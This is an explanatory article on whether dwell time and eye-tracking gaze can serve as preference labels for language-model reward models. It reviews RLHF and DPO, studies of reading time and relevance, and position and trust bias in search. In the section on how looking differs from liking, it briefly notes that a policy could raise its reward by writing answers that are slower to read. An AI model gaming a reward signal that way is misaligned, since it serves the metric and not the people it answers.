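# Dwell time and gaze as preference signals for reward models: how looking differs from liking

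## Implicit feedback, gaze and reward models: the terms and the question

Dwell time is how long an item stays in front of a person, and gaze is where their eyes rest. Search engines and recommender systems have long treated such records of attention as signs of what people want, and developers of language models have begun to do the same. Suppose a chatbot displays two answers side by side, and the user spends 40 seconds on the left one and 15 on the right, then closes the window. The user may have liked the left answer better, but they may also have found it confusing, or started on the left and run out of patience. Length alone could also explain the difference, since a person who reads four words a second needs 40 seconds for 160 words and 15 seconds for 60, whatever they think of either answer.

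### What counts as feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person volunteers or gives when asked, such as a star rating or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records while someone uses it and a developer interprets as a sign of preference, such as clicks, copying, scrolling, time spent or gaze. Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* classifies feedback as explicit when the user intends it to improve the system.

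In practice, researchers use these terms more loosely. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes the heart-shaped "Love Reaction" in Meta's chatbot as an implicit signal, but it is explicit feedback by the definition above because a user has to press and hold on a message and pick the heart.

Most implicit signals are recorded for only some answers. As Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a user may copy a good answer to a factual question into a document, but will rarely copy a conversational reply, however much they enjoyed it. The probability that a person looks at an item, or acts on it, whatever its quality, is called propensity. A copy is logged only when the user both likes the answer and bothers to act, so we can infer little from the absence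 of a copy. By contrast, dwell time is recorded for every answer that appears on a screen, but it is difficult to interpret.

Two research traditions use "dwell time" for different quantities. In web logs, it usually means how long a page or an answer stays on display, including any time the user is away. In eye tracking, it means the total time the eyes spend on an area, often over several separate looks, which is how the review *Digital health technologies in frontotemporal dementia* defines it. Kelly and Teevan, in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, an early bibliography of the field, noted that the time an object is on display need not match the time a person examines it, and that the time a person examines it need not match their interest. An eye tracker narrows the first gap but not the second.

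Much of the older evidence comes from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents. The target there is relevance, which is how well a document meets the searcher's need, usually as a person judges it. Relevance is close to preference, but a reader can clearly prefer one of two answers that both meet the need. Evidence that reading time tracks relevance therefore doesn't show whether it tracks preference between two competent answers.

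A confound is anything other than preference that changes the signal and varies between the items being compared. If the user in the example read at half the speed, the logged times would be 80 and 30 seconds, and the left answer's would still be longer. Reading speed therefore does not confound a comparison within one person, but it does confound a comparison of answers read by different people. Answer length confounds both kinds of comparison.

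### What an eye tracker records

As people read a page, their eyes stop, jump and stop again. For *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) tracked the eyes of students searching with Google. They describe a fixation as a stable gaze of roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds, during which a person takes in most visual information. A saccade, the rapid movement between two fixations, lasts about 40 to 50 milliseconds, and most researchers think people absorb very little during it.

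For reading, *Feedback beyond accuracy* gives slightly shorter typical values, 200 to 250 milliseconds for a fixation and 20 to 40 for a saccade. At this pace, 40 seconds of steady reading contains around 140 fixations, and 15 seconds a little over 50. About a tenth of a skilled reader's saccades go backwards, and these are called regressions.

The definitions are less settled than the figures make them seem. *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* collects published descriptions. One identifies a saccade by its function, bringing the line of sight to a point of interest, and another by its speed, up to 500 degrees a second.

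From the fixations researchers compute measures for each word. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, who added gaze measures to a reward model, list five:

- first fixation duration, the length of the first stop on the word
- go-past time, the fixation time that accumulates before the eyes move on to the right of the word
- total reading time, the summed duration of all fixations on the word
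- the number of fixations
- the proportion of readers who fixated the word at all

Adding up the total reading time for every word of an answer gives the gaze version of dwell time. An eye tracker or webcam can record these measures from a person reading (recorded gaze), or a model can compute them from the text alone (predicted gaze). Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used predicted gaze, which cannot show what a particular user thought of an answer because no user was involved.

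### How a reward model works

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for answers people would prefer. Developers use it in place of human judges to train a second model, the policy, which writes the answers. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect human judgements, train the reward model on them, then train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

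In the first step a person sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. Each judgement becomes a trio of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer. In the second step the developer typically starts from an existing language model and trains it to output a reward, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

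Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A reward one point higher than the other gives 0.73, and one three points higher gives 0.95. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them.

Training then minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model's prediction fits the recorded choice badly:

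loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the chosen answer one point below, the loss is 1.31. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to raise the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's, and the adjustment is larger the more wrong the prediction was.

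This loss doesn't depend on how an answer came to be labeled "chosen", so a developer could give that label to whichever answer a person spent more time on. Dwell time and gaze can also be inputs, with the person's stated choice still supplying the label. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took this approach, feeding gaze measures into the reward model alongside the text. The two uses carry different risks because a misleading input is only one of the things the model can use to predict the stated choice, whereas a misleading label is what the model learns to predict.

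Some reward models are trained without pairs of answers. Han and colleagues trained theirs on single answers, each labeled by whether it received a Love Reaction, and used the predicted probability of a Love Reaction as the reward.

The third step is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop in plain terms: the developers give the model a prompt, it writes responses, they rate these according to the reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. In symbols, the policy's weights move so as to increase

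average of r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Wang and colleagues note that developers often include this penalty to prevent excessive drift.

In the code editor Cursor, the choice of reward directly shapes when the autocompletion model offers a suggestion, which a programmer can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, illustrates the training method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. A policy that maximises this reward therefore offers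 a suggestion only when it has better than a one in four chance of acceptance, without anyone having to program that rule. The programmer's keypress sets the reward, so there is no separate reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a shorter path. It skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the policy on the chosen and rejected answers directly. The loss keeps its shape, but a quantity computed from the policy itself replaces the reward:

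r(answer) = β × log [probability under the policy / probability under a frozen reference model]

The more training has raised an answer's probability, the higher the answer scores. If training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, then with β at 0.1 the chosen answer scores 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, higher than the rejected one.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses the term "implicit reward model" for a language model whose own probabilities imply a reward. This sense of "implicit" is unrelated to implicit feedback. Such a model learns from the same data with the same loss as an ordinary reward model. Bad labels therefore harm models trained with DPO too, and the developer has no separate reward model to test beforehand.

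### Why developers want behavioural data

Few users leave ratings. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) put the share at 1 to 3% in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, whose IFLLM dataset pairs mouse and webcam-gaze records with stated preferences. That figure is weakly sourced. They took it from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on learning from dissatisfied users, where the only reference in the passage is a 2024 blog post on the website of the company Nebuly. Han and colleagues report a first-hand figure from Meta, where about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a Love Reaction. The two figures are compatible because the first counts users, while the second counts messages that receive one kind of reaction.

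The people who do respond may also be unusual. The *DRIFT* paper suggests that they often hold strongly positive or strongly negative opinions. At Meta the hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and companionship with the AI, and users often gave one to end a chat warmly. Asking more people more often has a drawback, because requests for feedback can disrupt the conversation (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*).

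Users' follow-up messages are a richer source, but they too cover only part of the traffic. In WildFeedback, a dataset of 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT that Wang and colleagues used for *DRIFT*, an automated method labelled 5% of conversations as showing satisfaction and 12% as showing dissatisfaction. More than four in five conversations have neither label, but all of them have a duration.

Joachims and colleagues argued in 2007 that, for search engines, implicit feedback costs much less than explicit feedback, comes in far larger quantities and puts no burden on the user, but is harder to interpret. It now also allows faster model updates than paid annotators can support. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor converts users' responses to its coding model into reward signals and can release an improved version as often as every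 five hours.

### Four ways looking parts from liking

Suppose, then, that a developer has the 40 seconds and the 15 and no rating. Even if the user's eyes really were on the text throughout, four things besides liking could have kept them there:

- The answer sat where people tend to look, for instance at the top of a list or on one side of the screen.
- It took longer to process, because it was long, dense, unfamiliar or badly written.
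- The act of choosing itself drew the eyes, so that the extra looking belonged to making a decision and would have been absent had the user only been reading.
- It held attention that the person would not endorse on reflection, as an alarming claim or a quarrel can.

Length and difficulty matter more to a reward model than position does, because the policy controls the text, while a developer can shuffle where items appear on the page. If the reward model treats slow reading as liking, the policy can get a higher reward by writing answers that take longer to read.

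## Dwell time on documents, and how it varies with task and reader

*Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval* (Morita and Shinoda, 1994) was an early test of whether people spend longer reading what they like. It looked for a way to filter messages on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, without relying on users to describe their own interests, as filtering programs of the time did. According to Oard and Kim, in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, the study followed eight users for six weeks and found a strong positive correlation between the time a user spent on a message and the rating the user gave it. In a simulation, a filter that treated every message read for more than 20 seconds as relevant found more of the relevant messages, with a smaller share of irrelevant ones among its results, than it did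 when it used the users' ratings.

Oard and Kim also describe two follow-ups. Konstan and colleagues (1997) gave volunteers modified news-reading software and found that recommendations based on reading time were nearly as accurate as those based on ratings. Kim, Oard and Romanik (2000) studied journal articles and found that people typically spent longer on a relevant abstract than earlier researchers had reported for a relevant Usenet message. Every article that participants printed was relevant, but they had looked at many of these only briefly, presumably because they planned to read them on paper.

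Claypool, Le and colleagues (2001) extended the test to web pages in *Implicit Interest Indicators*. They built a browser that logged clicks, mouse movement, scrolling and elapsed time, and asked users to rate each page as they left it. More than 80 people viewed over 2,500 pages. Time and scrolling correlated strongly with stated interest, but mouse clicks did not help predict it. Brown and Claypool's slides, *Curious Browsers*, give a median time of 13.4 seconds at one end of the five-point rating scale and 26.8 seconds at the other.

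The slides also report about 70% accuracy for predictions from time or scrolling, but they count a prediction as false only if it misses the user's rating by more than two points. On a five-point scale that is a very easy test, because guessing the middle rating every time would always pass.

Neither result shows how much of the extra time was due to longer texts. Kelly and Belkin, in *Reading Time, Scrolling and Interaction*, report that Morita and Shinoda found preference to be the major factor in how long a user spent on an article, which would make length a lesser factor, at least for Usenet postings. Claypool's browser did not record page size in the first study. It did in a second study, with about 80 people and 1,000 pages, and time on page no longer predicted interest to a statistically significant degree. The smaller number of pages could explain this, or page size could have accounted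 for part of the earlier result. Pew Research Center (2016) found that people on the web consistently spent more time on longer news stories than on shorter ones.

### Reading time and usefulness in search

Kelly and Belkin tried to repeat Morita and Shinoda's result with people who were searching. Six people each ran six searches on set topics, with instructions to save documents that covered different aspects of the topic. They opened 561 documents and saved 240. On average they spent 27.6 seconds on a document they saved and 25.6 on one they didn't, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which chance could easily produce.

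The set-up may have hidden a real effect. Morita and Shinoda's users had subscribed to their discussion groups and only had to read and rate, whereas these searchers had a time limit and worked on topics someone else had chosen. The measured reading time also ended when a searcher saved the document, so a good document that was recognised quickly had a short reading time.

For *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004), Kelly and Belkin studied people doing their own work. They gave seven doctoral students, each from a different programme, laptops that logged their activity in the background for fourteen weeks. The students named their own tasks, between 6 and 33 each, ranging from reading the news to buying a mandolin. Every week they assigned the pages they had viewed to these tasks and rated, on a seven-point scale, how useful each page had been for its task. They rated 4,845 documents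 in all.

For six of the seven students, display time had no statistically significant relation to usefulness. The seventh kept useful pages open longer, but the only clear differences were between pages rated 1 and pages rated 6 or 7.

Display time varied with the task, significantly for five of the seven students. Kelly and Belkin's cautious follow-up test identified only two of the specific differences. One student kept news pages open longer than shopping pages, and another kept news pages open longer than job-search pages. The students also differed widely from one another. White and Kelly later reanalysed these logs in *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information* and reported a mean display time of 6.5 seconds for one student and 42.5 for another, so a 20-second visit would be long for the first student but short for the second.

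This is weaker evidence against dwell time than it may look. Kelly and Belkin do not claim that their seven students represent anyone else. The students' average usefulness ratings also ranged only from 4.6 to 6.1 out of 7, since people rarely open pages that look useless. When most pages are useful, a link between time and usefulness is hard to detect. But a developer who wants to rank two competent chatbot answers would face the same narrow range.

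### Errors in the logged time

Kelly and Belkin also found by accident that two ways of logging display time can give unrelated results. The software on the laptops crashed several times, but the students' browsers also sent their page requests through a proxy, an intermediate server that kept its own log as a backup. For the 2,776 documents with times from both sources, the correlation was 0.013, indistinguishable from zero. Kelly and Belkin discarded the proxy times and kept the 58% of their data that came from the laptops.

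A likely reason is that a proxy records only requests for pages. If a student opened an article and then wrote in a word processor for ten minutes, the proxy log would show ten minutes of reading. The laptop software recorded activity in every application, so it could stop counting when the student changed applications. A few extreme values, such as a page left open overnight, can also strongly affect the correlation coefficient, so the two logs may have agreed better on ordinary visits than 0.013 suggests.

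Much of the later research uses times similar to the proxy's. In *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) measured the time between a click and the next click or query in a search engine's log. In *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time*, Liu, White and Dumais (2010) measured the time between one page visit and the next. They had to discard the last page of every session because no visit followed it, though that may well be the page where the user found what they were looking for.

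Looking away from the screen may matter less. *Implicit Indicators for Interesting Web Pages*, which checked whether users were looking at the monitor, reports that time on a page was related to interest whether or not they were paying attention to it.

### The 30-second rule and its repairs

To learn from millions of clicks, search engines usually count a click as satisfied if the user stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. Kim and colleagues credit this rule to Fox and colleagues (2005), who used a browser plug-in to collect satisfaction ratings from people as they searched. They found that search behaviour, including dwell time, correlated strongly with those ratings.

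The dwell time that indicates satisfaction depends on which users are asked, and when. *Explicit In Situ User Feedback for Web Search Results* used thumbs up or down ratings that a large commercial search engine requested when users pressed the back button to return to the results. A dwell time of 87 seconds best separated the two ratings, so a 50-second visit that counts as a success under the other rule would count as a failure here. Part of the gap may come from the sampling, because people who found what they needed and closed the window were never asked.

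White and Kelly tested whether it helps to set a separate threshold for each task or each person. They sorted the doctoral students' tasks into nine groups and, using 412 documents, set each threshold at the median display time. The single threshold for everyone was 11 seconds. The task thresholds ranged from 4 seconds for jobs and funding to 29 for teaching, and the personal thresholds ranged from 4 to 49 seconds.

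They then replayed the remaining 2,329 documents. Whenever a display time reached the threshold, the program treated the document as relevant, used it to choose six words to add to the query, and searched again. After 20 documents of feedback, task thresholds produced 44% more relevant documents in the top ten results than the single threshold did. Personal thresholds produced 20% fewer, and thresholds for each combination of person and task made almost no difference (2% fewer). After only two documents of feedback, none of the tailored thresholds helped. The effect sizes at 20 documents are uncertain because only 11 to 14 tasks, depending on the method, had enough data to count.

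Personal thresholds did harm, which is surprising given how much the students differed. White and Kelly suggest that different people doing the same kind of task may behave more alike than one person does across several tasks. A personal threshold combines a student's news reading, shopping and dissertation research, so it may fit none of them well. White and Kelly also acknowledge that the median may be a poor choice of threshold for individuals.

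Kim and colleagues adjusted for the page instead. They give the example of a searcher who spent 55 seconds on a hard-to-read page about abdominal aortic aneurysm and was dissatisfied, and another who spent 19 seconds on an easy page about what to serve with chicken parmesan and was satisfied. The 30-second rule gets both wrong. Their method sorts clicks into groups by features such as topic and reading difficulty, then estimates two distributions of dwell time for each group, one for satisfied clicks and one for dissatisfied ones. Bayes' rule shows how such distributions bear on a new click of duration t:

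P(satisfied | t, group) = P(t | satisfied, group) × P(satisfied | group) / P(t | group)

Suppose that on difficult medical pages, a visit is twice as likely to last 55 seconds when the searcher is dissatisfied as when they are satisfied. If half of all clicks on these pages satisfy the searcher, the probability that a 55-second visit did so is 1/3.

Kim and colleagues labelled 104,000 clicks automatically, counting the searcher as dissatisfied with a click if they then reworded the query. They estimated the distributions from 91,000 of these clicks and used the rest to tune their classifier's settings. They tested the classifier on 3,204 clicks that human assessors had judged, and it did significantly better than a baseline that used dwell time without adjusting for the page. However, the assessors were guessing other people's satisfaction from the page and the surrounding queries.

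Kim and colleagues also dropped most of the satisfied clicks from the test set to reach an even split. The assessors had labelled 82.8% of the original clicks as satisfied. If the formula uses that share, the 55-second medical click has a 71% chance of being satisfied, even though its duration lowers that chance. In live traffic, labelling every click as satisfied, regardless of dwell time, would match the assessors' judgment more than four times in five.

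### How visitors leave a page

Liu, White and Dumais dropped the question of satisfaction and studied the leaving itself. They borrowed a tool that engineers use to describe when machines fail, the Weibull distribution, and treated each departure from a page as a failure. What matters here is the hazard rate, which is the rate at which visitors who are still on the page after t seconds leave at that moment:

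h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks all dwell times by the same factor. The shape k determines whether people become more or less likely to leave as time goes on. The hazard, which is the rate at which the remaining readers leave, is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1.

Liu, White and Dumais fitted this curve to two weeks of logs from a browser plug-in, covering 205,873 pages with at least 10,000 visits each. k was below 1 on 98.5% of the pages, and λ was at most 70 seconds on 80%. Pages about education had a median k of 0.65. With that k and a λ of 70 seconds, a quarter of visitors leave within the first ten seconds, but only 9% of those still there after a minute leave in the next ten seconds.

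In this pattern, which they call "screen-and-glean", people first skim a page to decide whether it is worth reading, and those who stay then read it. Pages on less entertaining subjects, such as education and finance, had lower values of k than pages about travel or vehicles, which suggests that people screen them more harshly.

The data could also be explained by some visitors always being quick and others always slow. The quick ones leave first, so the hazard falls even though no individual has changed their behaviour. If screening is the right explanation, however, a very short visit is often a rejection, while the difference between one minute and two depends more on how much there was to read.

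In the last part of the study, Liu, White and Dumais trained a model to predict the dwell-time curve from the page alone. When the model could use only a page's words and length, length was the most informative feature, which supports this emphasis on the amount of text. The best version also used features such as the page's height and file size. For 724 of 955 test pages, it predicted the curve better than an average over all pages did. So a good part of dwell time is predictable before any particular reader arrives, and that part cannot reflect what the reader thought of the page.

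### When a short visit is a success

Less time is sometimes a better sign than more, although all of these thresholds are based on the opposite assumption. Search engines record a query as "abandoned" when the user clicks on nothing, and usually count it as a failure. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues discuss good abandonment, in which the results page has already answered the query. They note that the problem is worse on mobile devices, where search providers try to answer more queries without a click. A chatbot's answer resembles this case because there is no further page to open, so the record is the same whether a reader gets what they need in five seconds or gives up after five seconds.

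The same thing can happen after a click. Imagine four visits, two by people looking up the boiling point of ethanol and two by a student searching the literature for a thesis:

| Visit | Time on page | What happened | Label under the 30-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 8 s | Found the number at once | Dissatisfied (wrong) |
| Fact lookup | 40 s | Hunted for the number and gave up | Satisfied (wrong) |
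| Literature search | 70 s | Read the abstract and methods, then rejected the paper | Satisfied (wrong) |
| Literature search | 240 s | Read the paper and used it | Satisfied (right) |

The rule labels the 8-second success a failure and the 70-second failure a success. Separate thresholds for each task, as in White and Kelly's study, can fix the labels for the literature search, where a 90-second threshold labels both of the student's visits correctly. But no minimum time can label both lookups correctly, because the successful one was shorter. If a developer built training pairs for a reward model by marking the page with the longer visit as "chosen", the literature pair would be correct and the lookup pair would be backwards.

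## Where people look on a results page: position, trust and surrounding results

A system can measure dwell time only on pages that people open, and people choose those pages from a list that a search engine has already ranked. A click on the first result could mean that it was the best one, that the searcher never looked at the others, or that the searcher trusted the engine's ranking. All three produce the same entry in a click log. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used an eye tracker to tell them apart in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*.

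Cornell undergraduates had ten questions to answer with Google. Five asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and five asked for a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The students wrote their own queries and chose what to click. They knew the study was about searching, but not that the researchers were mainly interested in the results page. A proxy removed the advertisements and saved every page.

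In Phase I, 34 students saw Google's results in their original order, and the eye tracker produced usable data for 29 of them. Phase II had 22 students, 16 of them with usable data. Six of the 16 saw Google's own order, while the proxy swapped the top two results for five and reversed the whole list, usually ten results, for the other five. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything.

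Five judges, who were not among the searchers, then ranked the results by how promising they looked. They saw the same abstracts as the students (a title, a snippet of text and a web address). In Phase I, the abstracts were in random order, so Google's ranking could not sway the judges. When two judges each had a preference between two abstracts, they chose the same one in 89.5% of cases. A behavioural signal is unlikely to match the judges more often than they match each other, so 89.5% is a realistic upper limit for its agreement with them.

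### Looking and clicking by rank

Joachims and colleagues found that students looked at the first two results about equally often, and progressively less often at the third, fourth and fifth. Only the first five or six results fitted on the screen. Few students scrolled past these, but among those who did, rank made less difference to where they looked.

The first result received far more clicks than the second, although both drew about the same number of looks. Granka, Joachims and Gay (2004) found the same mismatch with viewing time in *Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search*, which analysed 397 queries from 26 students, apparently the same group as in Phase I. The students took an average of 7.78 seconds to choose a link. They spent almost equal time on the first two results but mostly clicked the first. A developer who ranked results by viewing time would therefore miss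 the strong preference for the first result that appears in the clicks.

The eye tracker also recorded that before students clicked the first result, they had looked at the second 57% of the time and the third 30% of the time. Before they clicked the third, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. On average, students worked down the list and rarely looked far below the link they chose.

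According to the review *Eyetracking in Online Search*, by Granka, Feusner and Lorigo, individual searchers viewed results strictly in order in only about a fifth of cases, and in roughly two thirds they skipped at least one result on the way down. The review also reports that eye trackers of the time typically had an error of one degree, which is 32 to 53 pixels on a 17-inch monitor, while a line of text is about 10 pixels high. Such a tracker can usually show which result a person looked at, but not which line.

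### Position, trust and the rest of the list

Position bias is people's tendency to examine an item more because of where it is. The Phase I viewing rates suggest this bias, but Google puts its best results at the top, so people may have looked there because of quality. Reversing the list separates the effect of position from that of quality. Students who saw the reversed list looked further down, and the average rank of the results they clicked went from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

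Both quality and position matter. If position had no effect, reversing a list of ten would have moved the average rank of the students' choices from 2.66 to 8.34 (11 minus 2.66). If only position mattered, the average would have stayed at 2.66. It actually moved about a quarter of the way. This estimate is rough, because only five people saw reversed lists and everyone wrote their own queries. The students weren't necessarily careless, since someone who reads from the top and stops at the first result that seems good enough would produce a similar shift.

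Trust bias is the tendency to choose a highly placed item because the system put it there, even after seeing a better one. To test for it, Joachims and colleagues compared the top two results, which had drawn about equal numbers of looks. These are the Phase II pages on which students clicked exactly one of the two:

| Order shown | Better result according to the judges | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
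|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's own | Neither | 9 | 1 |
| Google's own | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Neither | 11 | 3 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

People chose the better result more often when it came first, which suggests that position influenced their choice. In Google's own order, they chose it 19 times out of 20 when it came first, but only 2 out of 7 when it came second. Differences in quality could also explain this, because when Google's first result is better it may be much better, while a better second result may lead by very little. Swapping the results tests this explanation by putting Google's first result second. On the swapped pages, people still chose the better result 15 times out of 16 when it came first and only 7 out of 17 when it came second. In the journal version of the study, Joachims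 and colleagues give a probability of 0.003 for each difference arising by chance.

The 2005 paper concluded that students trusted Google, while the 2007 version concludes that position affects clicks and only conjectures that trust is the cause. That caution is justified because 43% of clicks on the first result in Phase I came with no recorded look at the second, so some students who passed over a better second result may never have seen it. Those clicks would reflect position bias in where students looked. Isolating trust would require counting only the pages where a student looked at both results before clicking.

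*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) kept the stronger conclusion, reporting that students strongly favoured higher links even when the abstracts were less relevant. Students examined the results more closely when the order was worse, but this did not make up for it. The paper offers little independent confirmation of the 2005 study because it used the same three orderings and its team included all five of the earlier researchers.

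The rest of the list also affects what a click means. Joachims and colleagues checked how judges had ranked each clicked result, with 1 as the best. The average rank was 2.10 for students who saw Google's order and 2.45 for those who saw it reversed, so people clicked on worse results when the list was worse. They call this quality-of-context bias, and it probably arises because people pick the best of what they have seen, even if none of it is good.

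However, the reversed list contained the same results as the original. A student who always clicked the top link, without comparing it with the others, would also have clicked on worse results in the reversed list. Comparing the two lists shows that a click doesn't mark a fixed level of relevance, but not how much of the change came from the neighbouring results and how much from position.

### Relative preferences from clicks

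To conclude from a click that a document is relevant, a developer would have to know how much the searcher trusted the search engine and how good the other results were. Joachims and colleagues considered both too hard to measure, so they instead asked what a click implies about the other results on the same page.

Their main rule was that a clicked result is better than any result above it that the searcher skipped. By this rule, if someone clicks on the first, third and fifth results, the third is better than the second, and the fifth is better than both the second and the fourth. The click on the first result gives no comparison. Position and trust both push people towards the top, so a person who skips a higher link to click a lower one probably does so because the lower one looked better.

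When judges rated the abstracts in Phase I, the preferences from this rule agreed with theirs 80.8% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. In Phase II, the rule agreed with the judges 83.1% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (82.5%). When the judges rated the pages behind the links instead, the rule's agreement fell to 78.2%, compared with 86.4% between judges. Searchers see only the abstract before they click, and some abstracts are misleading.

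Two other rules show how easily position can creep back in. One assumes that a later click is on a better result than an earlier click. The other assumes that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it. The table gives each rule's agreement with the judges' ratings of the abstracts, in per cent:

| Rule | Phase I | Phase II, Google's order | Phase II, top two swapped | Phase II, reversed |
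|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked over skipped above | 80.8 | 88.0 | 79.6 | 83.0 |
| Later click over earlier click | 67.2 | 75.0 | 36.8 | 28.6 |
| Clicked over unclicked just below | 84.1 | 75.6 | 66.7 | 70.0 |

The last rule looks like the best of the three in Phase I partly because its preferences always favour the higher result, and Google had usually put the better result higher. Joachims and colleagues calculated that a user who clicked the first link every time, regardless of what it was, would score 62.4% under this rule. Checking any behavioural signal against human ratings has the same problem when the lists are already well sorted, because a signal that only tracks position will look fairly accurate. The first rule showed no statistically significant drop when the order changed, although the Phase II figures have margins of seven to ten percentage points.

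The rule discards every click on the top result, the most common kind, and can only support moving a result up. It also assumes that people saw the results they skipped. Before clicks on the fifth result, the eye tracker had registered a look at the fourth only 64% of the time and at the first only 55%, though these percentages are consistent with a total of just 11 clicks. Later methods keep clicks on the top result and correct statistically for the chance that people looked at each rank.

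About 40% of the queries in Phase II led to no click. Joachims and colleagues could still infer preferences from these queries because people nearly always look at the top of the list. If a searcher clicked on nothing, reworded the query and then clicked on a result, the researchers inferred that this result was better than the top two from the first attempt. These preferences agreed with the judges 84.2% of the time.

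None of the rules uses time. A similar rule for gaze might count only the cases where someone looked longer at a lower result than at one above it, which would at least run against people's tendency to look more at higher results. The two studies didn't test such a rule, and it would have a problem that clicks avoid, because people also look for a long time at results they are struggling to judge.

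### Replications and newer pages

These findings come from a few dozen students at one American university, most of them confident searchers, using pages with ten plain links. Joachims and colleagues warn that results might differ for less experienced people or other page designs.

In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated Pan and colleagues' experiment with 25 students in Germany in April 2016. They used fixed queries, so everyone doing a task saw the same ten results in one of the three orders. After each task, the students themselves rated the relevance of every result from 0 to 100.

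Position still affected where the students looked. They looked at the top two places about equally in all three conditions, even when these held Google's ninth and tenth results. But their clicks followed relevance much more closely than the American students' clicks did. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks in the normal order, about 55% when it was in second place, and about half when it was at the bottom.

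A statistical model of the data shows the same split. It gives each factor an F value, which is larger when the factor is more clearly related to the outcome. For looking, the F value was 7.5 for position and 3.6 for relevance. For clicking, it was 8.3 for position and 33.7 for relevance. This suggests that gaze is more exposed to position bias than clicks are, which weakens the case for eye tracking as a purer signal of preference. But the evidence is thin. Most of the students were studying library and information management or a similar subject, so they may have been unusually good at judging results. They also rated the results after finishing the task, when they already knew which one had helped.

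Students looked at the reversed page for a total of 37.6 seconds per task and at the normal one for 16.5 seconds. A developer who treated viewing time as liking would wrongly conclude that they preferred the reversed page. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, similarly found that when they moved the result people needed further down the page, people searched for longer and were less likely to find it.

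Many results pages now open with an AI-written answer. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) showed 36 people imitation Google pages with an AI Overview above ten ordinary links. Participants looked at the overview for an average of 27.3 seconds and at all ten links for a total of 14.8 seconds, although the links contained 2.8 times as many words. Per word, they looked at the overview for 170 milliseconds, the first link for 100, the second for 70 and the third for 55. As in the older studies, participants clicked higher links more often, but the near-tie in looking time between the first two links did not reappear, at least per word.

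People looked at the part of the page visible without scrolling for about four times as long as they looked at the rest. Fixations lasted 232 milliseconds in both parts, so the difference came entirely from the number of fixations.

Allawati and colleagues suspect that people read the overview out of interest and not just because it came first. They point to an older study in which advertisements above the results drew less attention than the first result. That is plausible, but they never showed the overview lower down the page, so they can't tell whether its content or its position drew attention. They also found that when a participant looked at the links for longer, they tended to rate the results as less relevant (a correlation of −0.33), perhaps because people keep looking when they haven't found what they need.

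Clicks are becoming scarce on such pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 people in the US and found that they clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits. Developers therefore have little to learn from except dwell time and gaze, although position on the page affects both.

Unlike the order of search results, the placement of two chatbot answers side by side doesn't imply that one is better. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how people and language models evaluate answers in many languages, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the answers in the opposite order. The human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, and some of the changes were probably ordinary inconsistency. So position seems to have little effect on which answer people choose when asked to compare two.

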